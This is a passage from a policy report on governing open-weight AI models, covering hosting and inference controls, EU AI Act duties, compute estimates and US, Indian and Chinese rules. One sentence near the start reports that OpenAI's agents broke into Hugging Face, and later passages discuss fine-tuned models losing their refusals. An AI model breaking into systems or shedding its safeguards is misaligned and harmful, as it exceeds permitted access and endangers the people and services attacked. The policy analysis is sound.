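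Longer restraint would probably require an agreement among the leading developers, so that none of them loses by waiting. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and cite a United Nations scientific panel that calls shared thresholds urgent. The developers would also have to agree on how dangerous these models are, but their interests differ. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well be right, but OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

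### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can refuse to distribute a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or label it as modified. Tse and colleagues consider the sites a natural place for such controls because most people find models there.

Removing models is the simplest measure, but users tend to repost them elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the files, and users copied the models in that time. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Most could make sexual images of people who had never agreed to it.

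The ban still made the models harder to find for the merely curious. The site could have achieved more by removing the files without notice and telling other sites what it had removed. A shared list of fingerprints (short codes computed from each file) would let sites block exact copies automatically. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the list would stop only careless uploaders.

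Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find the models that break their rules. The sites host too many models, with too many different designs, and testing how a model behaves after tampering takes a lot of computing power. A site can make the task manageable by starting with models derived from the most capable ones. In early September, Hugging Face listed 40 derivatives of GLM-5.3, 37 of them compressed and three fine-tuned. Running a few hundred harmful requests through those 40 models takes far less work than testing all two million on the site.

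A site could show the results as a label, such as "refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original". The label would warn businesses that want a safe model when a fine-tuned version has lost its safeguards, but it would also help people find unsafe models. A site might therefore publish the label for small losses and restrict access when a very capable model has lost nearly all its refusals. Sites rely largely on uploaders to declare which model theirs is derived from, so an uploader can avoid the test by not naming the original.

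Identity checks can discourage casual misuse and give investigators a record of who downloaded a file. But if the licence allows redistribution, anyone who passes the check can legally upload the model to a site without one.

### What inference providers can do

Inference providers have more control than hosting sites because they run the model on their own machines. They can monitor requests and close accounts, much as a proprietary developer can. This control matters most for the largest models. GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed, and the most heavily compressed version that KIberblick lists needs 217 gigabytes, with a considerable loss of quality. Most people who want to use it, including most criminals, will find it easier to rent access than to run it themselves.

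Z.ai's licence requires any company that sells access to GLM-5.3 and has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months to pass a security review first. Z.ai decides what the review covers. It presents this condition as a safety measure, whereas Moonshot's and Mistral's hosting conditions mainly protect their income. But the condition covers only the largest cloud companies, which usually have the best security already. A criminal would more likely choose a small provider that asks few questions, and the licence places no requirements on small providers.

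Competition also weakens the controls. Seven providers were offering Kimi K3 when its weights came out. If six checked their customers' identity and one didn't, an attacker would need only that one. Checks by the other six would still be useful, because an attacker who doesn't compare providers may leave records with one of them. Providers could also warn each other about customers they have excluded, as banks do with suspected fraudsters.

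Developers can learn something about misuse even when they can't see it directly. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study how people abuse similar proprietary models, watch the modified versions that appear on hosting sites, and share reports of incidents. Developers can discover new kinds of attack this way, but can seldom tell who is behind them.

None of these measures affects a copy on a private machine, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to recall all the copies. Mistral uses this fact to sell Large 4. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". This appeals to a bank worried about an American export order, but it also means that a customer banned by every provider can still run the model.

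## What laws and governments require

No general law in the European Union, the United States, India or China forbids developers from publishing their models' weights. The EU has the strictest rules, which require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks whether or not the weights are public. These rules probably cover Mistral Large 4. American state laws on frontier models set such a high threshold that they probably don't cover any leading open-weight model. Indian and Chinese rules mostly apply to AI services and the content people make with them.

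| | Binding | Voluntary | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with lighter duties for some open-source models | Code of Practice | A higher threshold for the strictest duties |
| United States | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | White House reviews of some closed models | Federal tests before release; a ban on superintelligence |
| India | Labels on synthetic images, audio and video | AI Governance Guidelines | Clearer duties for each company in the supply chain |
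| China | Rules for public AI services; labels on synthetic content | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Security reviews for the strongest open-weight models |

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Since August 2025, the duties have applied to any developer that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

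Under the EU AI Act, the number of duties a developer has depends on the model's licence and on whether the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
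| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* describes the conditions for the open-source exemption as stringent. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer can't charge for the model and has to publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training code, so the conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

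Even exempt developers must summarise their training data. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral no points for explaining how it acquires data and quoted the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral can keep most of this information secret under the AI Act, because the official template requires general descriptions and a list of the most heavily used websites, not the data itself.

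### Estimating the compute behind Mistral Large 4

Mistral does not seem to have disclosed Large 4's training compute or how many tokens it was trained on. It has promised a detailed technical report. Until that appears, outsiders can only estimate whether the training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines accept two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of training × top speed × share of that speed achieved

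Franzen reports that training used 4,000 GPUs and took roughly two months. Mistral gives a more exact count of 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If Mistral ran all 3,800 for 60 days at 40% of that speed, the total is 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

The 40% is an assumption. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model imply about 33%, and at that rate Large 4 would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total drops below the threshold only if Mistral achieved less than about 20%. It could also be much higher than 2.0 × 10^25 if Mistral trained with 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process twice as fast.

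The second method multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 reaches 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens. To reach 2 × 10^25, Mistral would have needed 68 trillion, more than twice what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. That seems like a lot, so the hardware estimate may be too high. If Mistral used 30 trillion tokens, as Moonshot did, the total is 8.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

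However, developers must also count the compute used in later training. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after the preview came out. If it used all 3,800 GPUs for this at a tenth of their top speed, it added 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would raise even the lower estimate to about 1.05 × 10^25.

Large 4 is therefore probably slightly above the threshold, though a plausible set of assumptions puts it below. Mistral knows which is true, because developers have to estimate the compute before a large training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Mistral does not have to announce this publicly.

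### Whether the licence counts as open source

If Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral has the same duties whatever the model's licence. If it falls below the threshold, the exemption applies only if the licence qualifies, and it almost certainly doesn't.

The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that limit a model to research, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Mistral's licence requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. KIberblick explains that a company whose affiliate sells model hosting needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use, even if it only wants to build the model into its own product. This affects European cloud companies as much as American ones.

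Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has the same problem, since large hosting companies need a separate agreement. Willison (2026) counts it among the "janky licenses", his label for licences that sound open but don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Kimi K3 probably also exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a model with 104 billion active parameters would cross after training on 16 trillion tokens.

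Sarvam-105B clearly qualifies for the exemption. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and because it has only 10.3 billion active parameters, training it on even 30 trillion tokens would have taken only 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Sarvam can sell access through its API and keep the exemption, as long as the model stays free to download. Apertus, the Swiss model, should also qualify.

The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would be unwise to rely on a different reading.

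### What the strictest duties achieve for open weights

A developer whose model poses systemic risk can show that it meets its duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission has approved. Mistral signed it, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way.

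The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it concentrates on assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. Assessment before release suits open-weight models well, because a developer can test a modified copy before publishing anything, but monitoring suits them badly. Özcan and colleagues note that, because of this difficulty, the Code steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

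Signatories also promise to protect their weights from theft until they publish or delete them. Published weights don't need this protection because anyone can download them, so a developer can end an expensive security requirement by choosing to publish. The Code requires developers to send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release.

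The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

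The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but that does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The AI Office has most of its influence over an open-weight model before its release. Afterward, it can punish the developer, which may make the developer more careful with its next model.

### The argument over the threshold

The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023, when very few models had reached it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but had not committed to doing so at that point and seems not to have changed it since.

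France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). If the Commission raised it to 10^26, Large 4 would almost certainly escape the strictest duties. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, have also supported a revision.

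The compute threshold can already miss capable open-weight models, and raising it would make this problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi K2.5 is more capable and anyone can download it. Open-weight developers tend to follow other companies and train efficiently, so a compute threshold is likely to miss their models more often than those of the companies they follow. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and this power may matter more than the threshold for open-weight models.

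The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation that *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026) describes as an attempt to simplify the rules. The regulation also adds two prohibitions, in application since 2 December, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so an app that undresses people in photos is illegal even if it is free and open-source. It is less clear how far the bans apply to someone who uploads only a model's weights, because the Act distinguishes a model from the finished system that people use.

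The amendment also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems whose maker developed the underlying model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If Mistral builds a chat assistant on Large 4, the AI Office supervises both the assistant and the model. If a bank downloads Large 4 and builds its own assistant, a national authority normally supervises the bank's assistant.

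### Models that developers withhold from Europe

A foreign developer may try to avoid these duties by excluding Europe from its licence. IntuitionLabs reports that the licence for Tencent's Hunyuan models does not cover the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The model files still work in those places, so the exclusion mainly affects companies that respect licences.

Ruling out use in the EU also moves the legal burden. Freshfields explains that if a developer has clearly done so and a company builds the model into a product there anyway, the company takes on the duties of the model's provider. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen. Businesses with lawyers will probably choose another model, but the exclusion will not deter criminals.

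### The United States

The US federal government encourages open-weight models and has no binding rules on whether a developer may publish one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed releases to developers and promised a supportive environment for open ones.

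The US government came closest to controlling model weights in January 2025, when it issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for government review of certain frontier models for cybersecurity risks. The Next Web reports that it covers closed models and apparently not open ones so far. That is the wrong priority if the aim is to discover dangers in time, because a developer can still repair or restrict a closed model when a danger is discovered late, but cannot recall published weights. Even so, CAISI helped test Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and did not need an American law to do so.

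The most important binding law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

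SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so releasing a model's weights counts as deployment. It also includes a simple version of marginal risk, because developers don't have to count the danger from information that people can already find in similar form outside AI models.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his executive order cannot itself repeal them.

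Because their threshold is 10^26 FLOP, both laws have almost no effect on today's open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed the equivalent of 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, and Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters, would have needed about 300 trillion. Amazon may have to publish a safety framework because of other, larger models, but it probably doesn't have to file a report on Ergo with California. The laws will matter more if an American company releases an open-weight model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

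Two bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to government tests before releasing them, openly or otherwise. A company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's threshold is also 10^26 FLOP, so it would exclude the same models as the state laws.

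The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to a November article in the magazine Reason. Because the ban would cover building a model, it would apply whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights. It would stop Amazon, but not Moonshot, from releasing a covered model. Neither bill has become law. The House committee chairs' proposals are narrower, since they would restrict where Chinese models may be used and leave American developers free to publish.

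### India

India has no general AI law. The AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, advise against passing one for now. They recommend relying instead on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a new AI Safety Institute. They also recommend clarifying how the Information Technology Act applies to developers, deployers and users, which would help determine who is responsible for a downloaded model.

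The binding rules concern synthetic content. Since 20 February 2026, services that let people create realistic artificial images, audio or video have had to label them and, where technically feasible, attach permanent data that identifies their origin. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answer. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36.

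These rules apply to services, so they would cover a company that hosts an open-weight image model for the Indian public. They have little effect on someone who runs the same model at home and leaves out the label. The social network then has to recognise an unmarked fake. The rapid removal rule is more useful to victims because it applies whichever model made the image.

India has few requirements specific to text models such as Sarvam-105B. The government has more influence over Sarvam through subsidised GPUs than through regulation. For example, it could make future grants conditional on Sarvam testing a modified copy of each model before release.

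### China

China regulates AI services strictly but places few restrictions on publishing model weights. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, whether they run on open or closed models. Developers of influential services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

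The Measures clearly cover Moonshot's own chatbot in China. They exclude development that doesn't serve the Chinese public, so they don't clearly cover weights that Moonshot uploads for foreigners. Stanford's Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. This guidance considers a broader range of risks than the binding rules but carries no penalties. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 has advised open-source developers and communities to cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying each party's security obligations. Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI addresses many of the same topics.

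Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so a change in Chinese policy would affect the world's supply more than any American or European law. Recent signals suggest the government might require a security review before companies release frontier weights. If it does, Moonshot and Z.ai would have to comply. Such a review could protect hospitals in Portugal as well as in China. But a Chinese reviewer might clear a model that is dangerous abroad, or hold back a harmless one because it answers questions about Tiananmen Square.

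### International statements

No treaty deals with open weights. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration endorsing open-source AI for the public. The United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues criticise the declaration for not addressing the particular risks of advanced models.

The United Nations has since taken up the subject through its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess evidence. The panel cannot make rules. According to Tse and colleagues, its preliminary report from July 2026 calls shared and standardised risk thresholds an urgent need. They also cite the report on the loss of visibility after a model's weights are released.

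Shared thresholds would help most with comparisons between countries. The EU and California use compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and China uses none. A common test, such as one for hacking ability, would let governments agree on whether a release is dangerous while leaving each free to decide how to respond.

### What the policy options could achieve

Restricting releases keeps an ability from attackers only if the restriction covers every country whose developers have built models with that ability. If American law had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers would have lost nothing, because they could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

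Governments have some power over foreign models. The largest ones need data-centre hardware, so a law can require domestic hosting companies to check their customers and refuse to run certain models, though a criminal can rent a server in a country without such rules. Hugging Face is an American company and has to obey American orders, but the Chinese site ModelScope does not.

Light rules for open-source models let universities and small companies publish without hiring lawyers, and they add little risk when the model is weak. But a regulator can learn almost nothing about a model's danger from its licence. Under the EU's open-source exemption, a developer whose model is below the systemic-risk threshold can drop some duties by switching from Mistral's licence to Apache 2.0, which makes the model easier to spread and leaves it just as capable. This is tolerable because those duties are paperwork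 that would not have stopped an attacker. Extending the exemption to safety tests would be a serious flaw, and the EU is right to remove it for models that pose systemic risk.

Rules that require disclosure of test results place little burden on developers and let buyers, researchers and insurers compare models. Such a rule would have forced Z.ai to explain what it learned while it delayed GLM-5.3. But a developer can disclose that a model is dangerous and still release it. Disclosure works best on companies that care about their reputation with business customers. A detailed report on the attacks a model is best at could also guide criminals to it.

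**Compulsory testing.** An independent test before release gives the public evidence that doesn't come from the seller. British and American testers needed only days to produce a useful preliminary result on Kimi K3, so testing need not delay every release for months. A test has limited value if nobody has decided what result should stop a release, and no government has decided that for open weights. Even so, it's hard to see how any government could decide sensibly about a release without a test.

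**Licensing.** If developers needed official permission to publish, the government could refuse, or delay the release while defenders repaired their software. Of these options, only licensing lets someone other than the developer assess a particular release. But officials could abuse this power to favour large companies or political allies, and they might not explain their decisions. The US government did not specify the security concerns behind its June order against Anthropic. American developers might also object on free speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it's unclear whether a court would extend this to weights, which no human wrote and nobody can read.

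**A ban above a fixed threshold** is simpler and leaves officials less discretion, but a threshold based on compute would quickly lose its effect. At the historical rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched with about 1.3 × 10^24 in two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities while companies pressed them to raise it, as France and Germany have already done in Europe. A threshold based on measured abilities would last longer, but it depends on the same tests and agreement on what is too dangerous.

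**Investment in defence.** Governments can pay for security staff in hospitals, faster repair of widely used open-source software, and checks on DNA orders. Özcan and colleagues recommend pairing openness with such spending. It helps protect against misuse of Chinese, American and proprietary models, and it needs no foreign government's consent. But defence is slow and uneven. A hospital may take years to replace old equipment, and better software security does nothing for a woman whose neighbour makes sexual images of her on a laptop.

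The safest first step for a government is to build defences, because they work whoever publishes the next model. It could use compulsory testing to decide where to spend first. Licensing and bans would become much more useful if China and the United States adopted them together. Until then, when a country restricts only its own developers, the main effect is that people download models from other countries instead.
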